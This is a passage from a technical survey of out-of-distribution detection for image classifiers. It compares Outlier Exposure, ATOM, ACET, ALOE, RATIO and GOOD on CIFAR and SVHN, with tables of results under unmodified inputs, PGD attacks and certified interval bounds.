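| 5% | 93.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| 10% | 97.0 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 99.3 | 97.4 | 95.6 |

With half of the outliers actually being CIFAR-10 images, detection was still very good. Theory gives a reason for this. Let ρ = p_out/p_in be the density ratio for clean outliers and π the share of clean outliers in the mixture. The contaminated ratio is

$$\frac{\pi\, p_{out}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = \pi\rho(x) + 1 - \pi$$

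This still increases with ρ, so an ideal discriminator would rank all images exactly as before, but the contrast shrinks. With equal weights, an in-distribution image that resembles no real outlier should get an outlier probability of 0 when all the outliers are clean, 33% when half are clean, and 49% when only 5% are clean. A network with limited data and training time has trouble learning from such a weak signal.

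Fukuda and Aizawa address contamination by limiting the loss from any single image. Outlier Exposure penalises a class probability p by −log p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. A contaminating CIFAR-10 image therefore causes a very large loss, because the network gives almost no probability to any class but one. They keep only the first few terms of the Taylor series of −log p around p = 1. With two terms, the penalty is (1−p) + (1−p)²/2, which never exceeds 1.5. At p = 0.01 it is 1.48 instead of 4.61. With 5% real outliers, the truncated loss raised the AUROC from 87.4% to 95.0% on Textures and from 88.5% to 95.8% on Places365. With 50% real outliers, it made no difference on SVHN.

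These results suggest that the cats and trucks in the original tiny images did little harm, at least on far OOD data. Fukuda and Aizawa did not test on CIFAR-100, where an outlier set full of in-distribution objects might do more harm.

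## Adding adversarial training to natural-image outliers

Outlier Exposure trains on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training on outliers first perturbs each photograph to raise the current network's in-distribution score as far as possible. Its main purpose is to make the detector robust to attacks, but it could also affect detection of unaltered images. It might help, because the perturbation can erase faint cues, such as traces of resizing, that identify the training outliers but not the unseen sets. It might also hurt, because a network that learns to ignore small changes may lose fine detail it needs to recognise out-of-distribution images. Moreover, some tiny images already show CIFAR classes such as cats and trucks, and a perturbation can only push these images closer to those classes.

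### Background classes from four image sources

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) compared several sources of outliers under adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a background class of 5,000 images, the same number as in each CIFAR-10 class. The images came from MNIST, ImageNet, VOC12 (photographs of everyday objects) or a website that serves random photographs. Another network used all four sources, with a separate background class for each.

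To test the networks, they attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with PGD, at a radius of 8 on the 256-level brightness scale. The attacker picked a CIFAR-10 class at random and succeeded if the network assigned the image to that class. The table gives the attacker's success rate in percent, so lower is better.

| Training outliers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | VOC12 | Random photographs | Gaussian noise |
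|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 22.9 | 44.9 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 88.6 |
| MNIST | 0 | 24.4 | 42.9 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 21.2 | 7.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| VOC12 | 5.1 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Random photographs | 6.6 | 23.2 | 39.1 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 42.3 |
| All four | 0 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

Adversarial training on ImageNet or VOC12 transferred to other datasets, but training on MNIST hardly did. With ImageNet as the outliers, no attacks on noise succeeded, and attacks on VOC12 and the random photographs succeeded less often. Training on the random photographs transferred poorly, even though they are natural images. It nearly eliminated successful attacks on other photographs from the same website, but made little difference on ImageNet and none on VOC12. If the website served some photographs more than once, the network may have seen some of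 the test images in training.

VOC12 was the hardest set of photographs for every network except the one trained on it, and even against that network 32.2% of the attacks succeeded. Its 20 categories include aeroplanes, birds, boats, cars, cats, dogs and horses, all of which have a counterpart in CIFAR-10. Many of these supposed outliers therefore show in-distribution objects that a good classifier should recognise.

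The protection was weaker against larger perturbations. At a radius of 16, attacks on noise succeeded only 5.4% of the time against the network trained on ImageNet outliers, but attacks on VOC12 succeeded 84.8% of the time. Attacks on noise succeeded every time against the network trained on VOC12 and 51.4% of the time against the one trained on all four sources.

These rates understate how many attacked images a network accepts, because an attack counts as a failure if the network assigns the image to the wrong CIFAR-10 class, even though the network did not flag it. For example, the network in the first row has no background class, so it assigns every MNIST digit to some CIFAR-10 class, yet the attack success rate for MNIST is only 5.1%.

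Sehwag and colleagues measured detection of unmodified images as the share that the network assigned to a background class. ImageNet and VOC12 were again the best sources, generalising well to their own held-out images and to the other datasets. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1 percentage point with one source and by 3.1 points with all four. Because every network in the comparison used adversarial training, the experiment shows which sources transfer, but not whether the adversarial step improved or worsened the detection of unmodified images.

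In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) retrained a version of this method with tiny images in a single background class. On CIFAR-10, the retrained version accepted from 4.7% (SVHN) to 43.8% (Places365) of unmodified foreign images. It averaged 25.0% over six unseen datasets, compared with 3.7% for Outlier Exposure. They again kept the background class as small as the other classes, with 5,000 tiny images for CIFAR-10 and only 500 for CIFAR-100, where the method accepted 93.4% of the foreign images.

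The comparison is somewhat unfair to the background class, because this version outputs only a yes or no at a fixed threshold, which rejected just 1% of the CIFAR-10 images instead of the usual 5%. A stricter threshold on the background-class probability would have caught more foreign images. The small number of outliers probably also hurt detection, since Outlier Exposure had needed about 50,000.

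### Outlier mining in ATOM

ATOM, short for "adversarial training with informative outlier mining", also uses an outlier class, but trains it on many more tiny images and selects them by difficulty. Chen and colleagues noticed that a CIFAR-10 network soon gives most tiny images an outlier probability close to 1. Training on more of these easy images then improves it little. In each epoch, ATOM follows these steps.

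1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing the CIFAR images.
2. Compute the current network's outlier probability for each one.
3. Sort the images from the lowest probability to the highest, so that the hardest come first.
4. Skip a fraction q of the list and keep the next 100,000 images.
5. Train on these outliers and the labelled images for one epoch. In each batch, alter half of the outliers with PGD and leave the other half unchanged.

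The attack takes five steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(u)\right]$$

with λ = 1, where z is a mined outlier. Mining and the attack both make the outliers harder, but in different ways. Mining picks photographs that already look in-distribution to the network, while the attack makes small changes to the pixels of whichever photographs were picked.

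The fraction q is needed because the hardest tiny images may not be outliers. For a CIFAR classifier, they are likely to include pictures of its own classes. The table shows the average share of unmodified out-of-distribution images that ATOM accepted as in-distribution at a threshold that kept 95% of the in-distribution images.

| Fraction q skipped | SVHN classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
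|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The hardest images were the best outliers for the SVHN classifier, since tiny images contain few house numbers. Skipping the hardest eighth of the list gave better results for the two CIFAR classifiers. The improvement was much larger for CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes should match more of the tiny images.

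Chen and colleagues chose q based on the average error on 10,000 held-out tiny images, both unmodified and altered in three ways. They selected 0 for SVHN, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 value favours robustness, and a smaller q would have given better results on unmodified images.

### A theoretical argument for mining

Chen and colleagues also analysed mining in a simple model. The in-distribution data follow a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A detector accepts all points within some radius of a centre u. Nearly all in-distribution points lie at a distance of about σ√d from μ, so the detector works if u is within about γσ of μ, where γ describes the margin between in-distribution and foreign inputs.

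Without outliers, the number of in-distribution examples needed to estimate the centre this well grows as d/γ². If there are also outliers on a sphere around μ, just outside the in-distribution data, the detector accepts some of them when u is too far to one side. Moving u until the detector accepts none reduces the number of in-distribution examples needed to about d/γ⁴. With d = 3,072, as for a small colour image, and γ equal to the eighth root of d, the number falls from about 410 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

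In the more realistic version, only a small fraction ν of the outliers lie on this sphere. Most are so far away that even a bad detector rejects them, and another fraction ν are in-distribution examples included by mistake. These are harmful because a good detector accepts them and so appears to make errors. The remedy is to keep only outliers whose distance from a provisional centre falls within a certain range, which removes the easiest and the hardest, much as ATOM does with its sorted list.

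In the general result, the number of outliers required grows as e^(Cγ⁴), where C is a constant. In the example above, γ⁴ is about 55, so even C = 1 would require more than 10²³ outliers. If the outliers are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, about d/(ν²γ²) are enough, which is roughly 41,000 for ν = 0.1. As in the one-dimensional example with a uniform surrogate, the outliers have to surround the in-distribution data. No one can check whether they do for photographs, and a real network's decision boundary is not a sphere around its data. The analysis gives a reason why mining could help, but no estimate of how much it should help on SVHN or Places365.

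### ATOM on six unseen sets

The six unseen sets were SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN (another collection of scenes) and two versions of LSUN, one made of small patches cropped from the photographs and the other of whole photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The next table gives the percentage of unmodified images that each detector accepted. All networks are DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10. For ACET, Chen and colleagues replaced the original noise with tiny images and used the same radius as in ATOM. The value for ATOM on SVHN is calculated from the average.

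| Unseen set | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | ACET on tiny images | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.2 | 1.6 | 31.5 | 0.7 |
| LSUN, cropped | 27.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 43.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| iSUN | 46.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Textures | 64.7 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| Places365 | 62.0 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 6.3 |
| Average | 50.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 1.7 |

ATOM accepted the fewest images from every set, but Outlier Exposure had already solved most of the problem without adversarial training. SOFL, a method with five outlier classes and no adversarial training, accepted 2.8% of images on average.

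CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data left more room for improvement. The next table gives AUROC in percent.

| Unseen set | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | ACET on tiny images | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 76.0 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| LSUN, cropped | 84.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 96.3 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 76.4 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| iSUN | 75.7 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 96.6 |
| Textures | 70.1 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
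| Places365 | 73.7 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| Average | 76.1 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.1 |

Most of ATOM's advantage over Outlier Exposure comes from two sets, iSUN and the shrunk LSUN. On Places365, which also consists of scenes, ATOM did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure scored 13 points higher on the cropped LSUN than on the shrunk version, though both come from the same photographs, so how images are prepared can evidently matter as much as what they show. ATOM may gain so much on iSUN and the shrunk LSUN because it responds to some trace of shrinking, but this is untested here.

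None of the six sets is near OOD the way CIFAR-100 is for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In earlier experiments, the choice of outliers mattered most for detecting the other CIFAR dataset. The ATOM results do not show whether mining or the attack helps with that task.

Chen and colleagues removed the two parts of the method one at a time to separate their effects. The table gives averages over the six unmodified sets.

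| Outliers | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accepted | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, attacked | 2.65% | 99.11 | 51.50% | 89.62 |
| Mined, not attacked | 1.87% | 99.28 | 36.94% | 92.61 |
| Mined, attacked (ATOM) | 1.69% | 99.20 | 32.30% | 93.06 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the adversarial step, because they differ only in whether the attack altered the outliers. The attack made no real difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the share of accepted images by 4.6 percentage points and raised AUROC by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so even the CIFAR-100 difference could be due to chance. Mining had a much larger effect, 19 points on CIFAR-100, and could be used without any attack.

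Adding the attack and mining did not reduce classification accuracy. ATOM reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 75.1% for ordinary training. Training ATOM took about 21 hours on one GPU, while Outlier Exposure took 5 hours.

### Cropped ImageNet photographs in place of tiny images

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different surrogate, ImageNet-RC, made by taking a random 32-by-32-pixel crop from each of about 1.3 million 64-by-64 ImageNet images. Each crop covers about a quarter of the image and often cuts off most of the object, so they expected few crops to show a CIFAR object, although ImageNet has many of the same classes. The table gives the average percentage of unmodified foreign images that each detector accepted.

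| Method | CIFAR-10, tiny images | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | CIFAR-100, tiny images | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.7 | 9.7 | 49.2 | 18.5 |
| ACET | 12.3 | 10.7 | 50.9 | 19.8 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 4.1 | 32.3 | 15.5 |

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, changing the surrogate outlier dataset had a far larger effect than adding an attack during training. Plain Outlier Exposure with ImageNet-RC accepted fewer out-of-distribution images than ATOM with tiny images. For CIFAR-10, both methods worked better with tiny images than with ImageNet-RC.

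Contamination may explain part of the difference. With ImageNet-RC, ATOM worked best at q = 0 for all three in-distribution datasets, so the hardest crops were useful outliers rather than in-distribution images. Tiny images presumably contain more pictures of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 than of the ten in CIFAR-10, so switching to ImageNet-RC could help more on CIFAR-100.

### ACET on tiny images and on smoothed noise

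ACET is the only method here that researchers trained on both kinds of outliers. The next table compares Hein and colleagues' AUROC results (in percent) for ACET trained on smoothed noise with those for ACET trained on tiny images, and includes each study's ordinary network for reference. The noise study used LSUN classrooms, while the other used shrunk LSUN photographs of all ten scene types.

| In-distribution data | Unseen set | Ordinary | ACET on smoothed noise | Ordinary | ACET on tiny images |
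|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 98.1 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 87.2 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 91.2 | 76.0 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 69.0 | 69.8 | 76.4 | 88.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 94.5 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 100.0 |

Under attack, training on smoothed noise helped the CIFAR classifiers detect house numbers but not scenes, while training on tiny images helped them detect both. The pattern was the same without an attack. Adversarial training on noise does not make up for the lack of photographs in training, even though the noise study used a radius of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 used with tiny images.

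On SVHN, the CIFAR-10 classifier gained more from noise than from tiny images. The tiny images are probably not the cause, since Outlier Exposure used the same collection and accepted only 1.6% of the SVHN images, whereas ACET accepted 31.5%. The ACET network also had a lower classification accuracy, 91.5% compared with 94.8%, which suggests that its training went badly.

Results with a second architecture support this reading. When Chen and colleagues used a WideResNet instead of a DenseNet, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET accepted 3.2% of foreign images on average, nearly the same as the 3.0% for Outlier Exposure. With an average of 3.2% over six sets, the rate on any one set can be at most about 19%, so the failure on SVHN must have been milder than with the DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, ACET was within 2 percentage points of Outlier Exposure with either architecture.

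*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* reports similar trouble. With a large network on CIFAR-10, the attack seemed to stop working during ACET training, and the researchers had to switch to a smaller network. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network failed too, so they left ACET out of that comparison. Once the attack stops finding harder versions of the outliers, the network no longer gets the intended adversarial training. A poor result for ACET may therefore reflect a failed run rather than a drawback of adversarial training itself.

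### ALOE and RATIO

Two other methods keep the K class outputs, use a uniform target for the outliers, and perturb the in-distribution images as well. Both minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{in}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{out}} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z+\delta)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, in which the altered image keeps its correct label. The second trains the model to predict equal class probabilities on the altered outlier. Setting both radii to zero gives Outlier Exposure, and setting only ε_in to zero gives the later form of ACET.

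*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALOE, whose error bound came up in the theory. ALOE uses tiny images as outliers, with λ = 0.5. Both perturbation radii are 1/255 in the maximum norm, so no pixel value changes by more than one brightness level.

RATIO, the method of *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measures perturbations by their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. On small images, ε_out is 1 and ε_in is 0.25 or 0.5. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a norm of 1 changes each by about 4.6 brightness levels, and a norm of 0.25 by just over one. An attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels, which a limit on the maximum norm would prevent. RATIO uses tiny images as outliers for the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, and the remaining ImageNet classes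 for a version of ImageNet with restricted classes.

### The cost of perturbing in-distribution images

Both studies trained some networks without outliers, which shows how ordinary adversarial training affects the detection of unmodified out-of-distribution images. The next table lists both studies' results as AUROC in percent, averaged over each study's unseen sets. The RATIO results use its smaller in-distribution radius of 0.25. A dash marks a combination the study did not report.

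| In-distribution images attacked | Outliers | ALOE study, CIFAR-10 | ALOE study, CIFAR-100 | RATIO study, CIFAR-10 | RATIO study, CIFAR-100 | RATIO study, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 91.6 | 71.9 | 94.2 | 84.0 | 96.9 |
| Yes | None | 87.2 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 79.4 | 97.0 |
| No | Not attacked | 98.5 | 87.7 | 96.5 | 91.9 | 99.6 |
| Yes | Not attacked | 97.8 | 84.6 | – | – | – |
| No | Attacked | – | – | 94.7 | – | 99.8 |
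| Yes | Attacked | 98.3 | 83.7 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 99.9 |

Adversarial training on in-distribution images alone made detection worse in three of the five columns and hardly changed it in the other two. In the ALOE study, the share of out-of-distribution images that the CIFAR-10 network accepted rose from 51.7% to 67.0%. In the RATIO study, increasing the radius from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the AUROC further, to 88.9% for CIFAR-10, 75.6% for CIFAR-100 and 91.0% for SVHN.

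The size of the effect also depends on details of the training. The RATIO study tested a published CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had adversarially trained at a radius of 0.5. It matched the classification accuracy of the study's own network (90.8%), but its AUROC was 7 points lower, at 81.8%.

Training on outliers more than makes up for this loss. In every column, the networks trained on both attacked in-distribution images and outliers beat the ordinary network. Outliers also removed the effect of the radius. With RATIO, increasing the radius from 0.25 to 0.5 left the AUROC at about 87% for CIFAR-100 and 99.8% or more for SVHN, and raised it from 95.0% to 95.6% for CIFAR-10.

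Even with natural-image outliers, adversarial training worsened detection of unmodified images on both CIFAR datasets. Plain Outlier Exposure beat ALOE and RATIO by 0.2 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-100. RATIO beat Outlier Exposure only on SVHN, by 0.3 points.

In the ALOE study, the loss came mainly from attacking the in-distribution images. With unattacked outliers, this lowered AUROC by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. Attacking the outliers as well recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, where the share of out-of-distribution images accepted as in-distribution fell from 10.5% to 5.5%, but lowered AUROC by another 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. On a third dataset, German traffic signs, all the networks trained on outliers scored above 99.7%, which left little room for improvement.

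The RATIO study gives weaker evidence that the in-distribution images are the cause. Its ACET network for CIFAR-10 was trained with attacks on only the outliers, and still scored 1.8 points below Outlier Exposure. But ACET used a smaller network because the large one failed, so the difference may come from the architecture. ATOM leaves the in-distribution images unaltered and has a separate output for outliers, and in its matched comparison the attack did no measurable harm. These results give little reason to add the attack if only unmodified images matter, since better selection of the outliers brought larger gains with less computation.

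## Detection under attack and certified guarantees

Adversarial training on outliers did little to improve detection of unmodified images, but its main purpose is to resist attacks. The attacks used in training modify only the training outliers, while a real attacker can start from any image. Robustness therefore has to transfer to unseen datasets, just as ordinary detection does.

### Worst-case AUROC

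Let h(x) be a detector's in-distribution score, for example its top class probability. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, define the worst-case AUROC as

$$P\left( h(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} h(z') \right)$$

where x is a random in-distribution image and z a random OOD image. The attacker may change each OOD image separately, within the radius ε, and leaves the in-distribution images alone.

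Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds an altered image with a high score, but another may score higher, so the AUROC after an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. A certificate proves that no image within the radius scores above a certain ceiling, so the AUROC computed from these ceilings is a lower bound.

For example, suppose three in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and an OOD image scores 0.3. The AUROC is 100% because all three in-distribution images score higher than the OOD image. If an attack raises the OOD image's score to 0.7, only two of the three still score higher, and the AUROC falls to 67%. If a certificate shows that no allowed attack can raise that score above 0.85, only the image scoring 0.9 is guaranteed to stay higher, so the guaranteed AUROC is 33%. The true worst-case AUROC lies between 33% and 67%.

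A low AUROC under attack is therefore solid evidence that a detector is weak, but a high one may only mean that the attack was poor. A low guaranteed AUROC is also ambiguous, because a detector without a certificate gets 0% however robust it is.

A detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 50% at every radius, with ties counted as half, because an attacker cannot change its score. A guaranteed AUROC near 50% is therefore useful only if the detector also does well on unmodified images.

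### The robustness reported for ATOM

Chen and colleagues attacked their test images with 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255, as in ATOM's training. The table gives percentages averaged over their six unseen sets. "Accepted" is the share of attacked OOD images that the detector classified as in-distribution at a threshold that kept 95% of the in-distribution images. All the methods used tiny images as outliers.

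| Method | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accepted | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 99.9 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| ACET | 74.5 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 59.5 |
| Outlier class, random attacked outliers | 44.3 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 58.8 |
| Outlier class, mined unattacked outliers | 99.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| ATOM (mined and attacked) | 20.6 | 88.9 | 38.7 | 88.0 |

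Detectors trained without adversarial examples failed under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Outlier Exposure accepted only 3.7% of unmodified out-of-distribution images but almost all of the attacked ones. ATOM seemed to keep most of its detection ability, and to need both outlier mining and adversarial training to do so. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, its AUROC under attack was 98.0%.

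A longer attack of 100 steps with five restarts lowered ATOM's AUROC to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on CIFAR-100, so the 40-step results were not the worst case.

For the CIFAR-100 network, ATOM's AUROC on SVHN was 93.68% both before and after the 40-step attack, and it accepted 37.78% of SVHN images as in-distribution both times. An attack with full access to the network should change these figures at least slightly, even if the network is robust. The lack of change suggests that the output was too flat to give the attack a gradient, as may have happened with some images in the smoothed-noise experiments. Adversarial training on outliers encourages such flatness.

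### Stronger attacks on the published networks

Meinke and colleagues attacked the networks that Chen and colleagues published. They combined several gradient searches from varied starting points with a search that needs no gradients, and kept the most successful result for each image. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, which is less than a third of the 8/255 that the detectors were trained to withstand. The table gives AUROC in percent.

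| In-distribution data | Unseen set | ATOM, unattacked | ATOM, attacked | ACET, unattacked | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 8.6 | 95.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 99.7 | 40.0 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.6 | 18.8 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 0.2 |
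| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6 | 0.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 97.5 | 9.3 | 96.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 98.5 | 15.0 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

Both ATOM networks failed on every set, as did the CIFAR-100 network trained with ACET. Both studies use SVHN as an unseen set, so their AUROCs under attack can be compared directly on it. The original figure for ATOM on CIFAR-10 is calculated from the average over the six sets.

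| Network | Original attack, radius 8/255 | Stronger attacks, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 8.6 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 0.2 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 69.4 | 87.6 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 86.9 | 0.0 |

Only ACET on CIFAR-10 held up, though it had looked the weakest of the four networks. Its higher score in the second column is consistent with the smaller radius. The other three had apparently looked strong because the original attack got stuck. The comparison did not include ALOE, which trains for a far smaller radius of 1/255, so even a successful test of it would provide little evidence about attacks at 8/255.

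Robustness learned on tiny images can transfer, despite ATOM's failure. In their earlier work on certified detection, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their own ACET network for CIFAR-10 on tiny images, at a radius of 0.01. Under attack at that radius, its AUROC was 74.5% on CIFAR-100, 88.0% on SVHN, 91.2% on LSUN classrooms and 98.9% on uniform noise, compared with 11.0%, 3.7%, 20.0% and 75.7% for Outlier Exposure with the same architecture. Two separately trained ACET networks thus stayed robust on datasets they had never seen, including near OOD data. These AUROCs are still upper bounds on the worst case, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their attacks may overestimate the robustness of some methods.

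The re-evaluation also reports unattacked results on near-OOD data, which the ATOM study did not test. ATOM's CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 64.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary network and 83.9% for Outlier Exposure. The architectures differed, but ATOM's score is the outlier-class probability, which also performed poorly on near-OOD data with OpenImages.

Chen and colleagues also tested ATOM's robustness without using gradients. They gave each OOD image 75 common distortions, such as blur, noise and simulated weather at five strengths, and kept the version the detector scored as most in-distribution. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted an average of 25.3% of these images as in-distribution, compared with 56.3% for Outlier Exposure. Mining without adversarial training reduced the figure to 30.6%. On CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 93.2%, so its resistance to distortions did not carry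 over to the harder task.

### ATOM and ACET retrained on OpenImages

Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with the original code, using OpenImages as the outliers and a radius of 0.01. The table gives the CIFAR-10 networks' AUROC in percent.

| Test set | ATOM, unattacked | ATOM, attacked | ACET, unattacked | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 86.0 | 4.0 |
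| SVHN | 94.4 | 24.1 | 99.3 | 4.6 |
| Places365 | 82.6 | 22.0 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| iSUN | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenImages (same source) | 73.4 | 22.3 | 81.7 | 5.6 |

The last row explains most of the others. These networks had little robustness to transfer because they were not robust even on held-out photographs from OpenImages, the source of their training outliers. The problem was the adversarial training itself rather than the distance between OpenImages and the unseen sets.

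Shrunk LSUN and iSUN are surprising exceptions because both contain scenes, as Places365 does. A network that recognised scenes as out-of-distribution should have done well on all three. Shrinking the images may have left artifacts, which were already a possible reason for ATOM's gains on these two sets. Such artifacts would explain the result if they are too strong for a small perturbation to hide. Uniform noise was just as easy to detect, with both methods reaching an AUROC of at least 99.9% under attack. A robustness test on noise or on these two scene sets alone would have missed the failure.

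For the retrained CIFAR-100 networks, ATOM's AUROC under attack was 50.3% on CIFAR-10, 67.0% on SVHN and 75.6% on classrooms, but its classification accuracy was only 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary network. ACET's AUROC under attack stayed below 3% on all three sets. Meinke and colleagues report that training outcomes varied for both methods, and that some runs produced almost no robustness.

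### Interval bounds in GOOD

Certified methods replace the search for an adversarial image with a calculation that covers all images within the radius. GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), from Bitterwolf and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation, which passes a range for every value through the network instead of a single number.

1. Each pixel x becomes the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
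2. In each layer, the upper end of a neuron's interval takes the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. The lower end does the reverse.
3. The ReLU function sets any negative end to zero.
4. At the output, the procedure yields a ceiling u_kl on the difference f_k − f_l between the scores of each pair of classes.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from the inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. Then a can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and b from 0.3 to 0.5. The neuron's value is at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

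The ceilings on the score differences limit the top class probability of every image z′ within the radius:

$$\max_k p_k(z') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

If no class score can exceed another by more than 1, a ten-class network's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. A GOOD network for CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to keep its confidence below 22.7% on one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee under any perturbation within a radius of 0.01.

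The bounds are always valid but can be loose, because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The bounds get looser from layer to layer, which restricts GOOD to fairly shallow networks.

Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on in-distribution images plus a penalty on the outliers. The penalty is log(u²/2 + 1), where u is the largest of the ceilings u_kl. The logarithm keeps early training manageable, when u can be enormous. At u = 100, the penalty is only 8.5. The radius and the penalty's weight also increase gradually during training.

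Tiny images that show CIFAR-10 classes cause a further problem, because guaranteeing low confidence around a picture of a cat conflicts with high confidence on the cats in CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore rank the outliers in each batch by certified penalty, apply the full radius only to a chosen share with the lowest penalties, and use a radius of zero for the rest.

### GOOD on unseen sets

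That share controls a steep trade-off. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, in percent, at a radius of 0.01.

| Share of outliers trained at full radius | Unattacked | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| 80% | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 90% | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 100% | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

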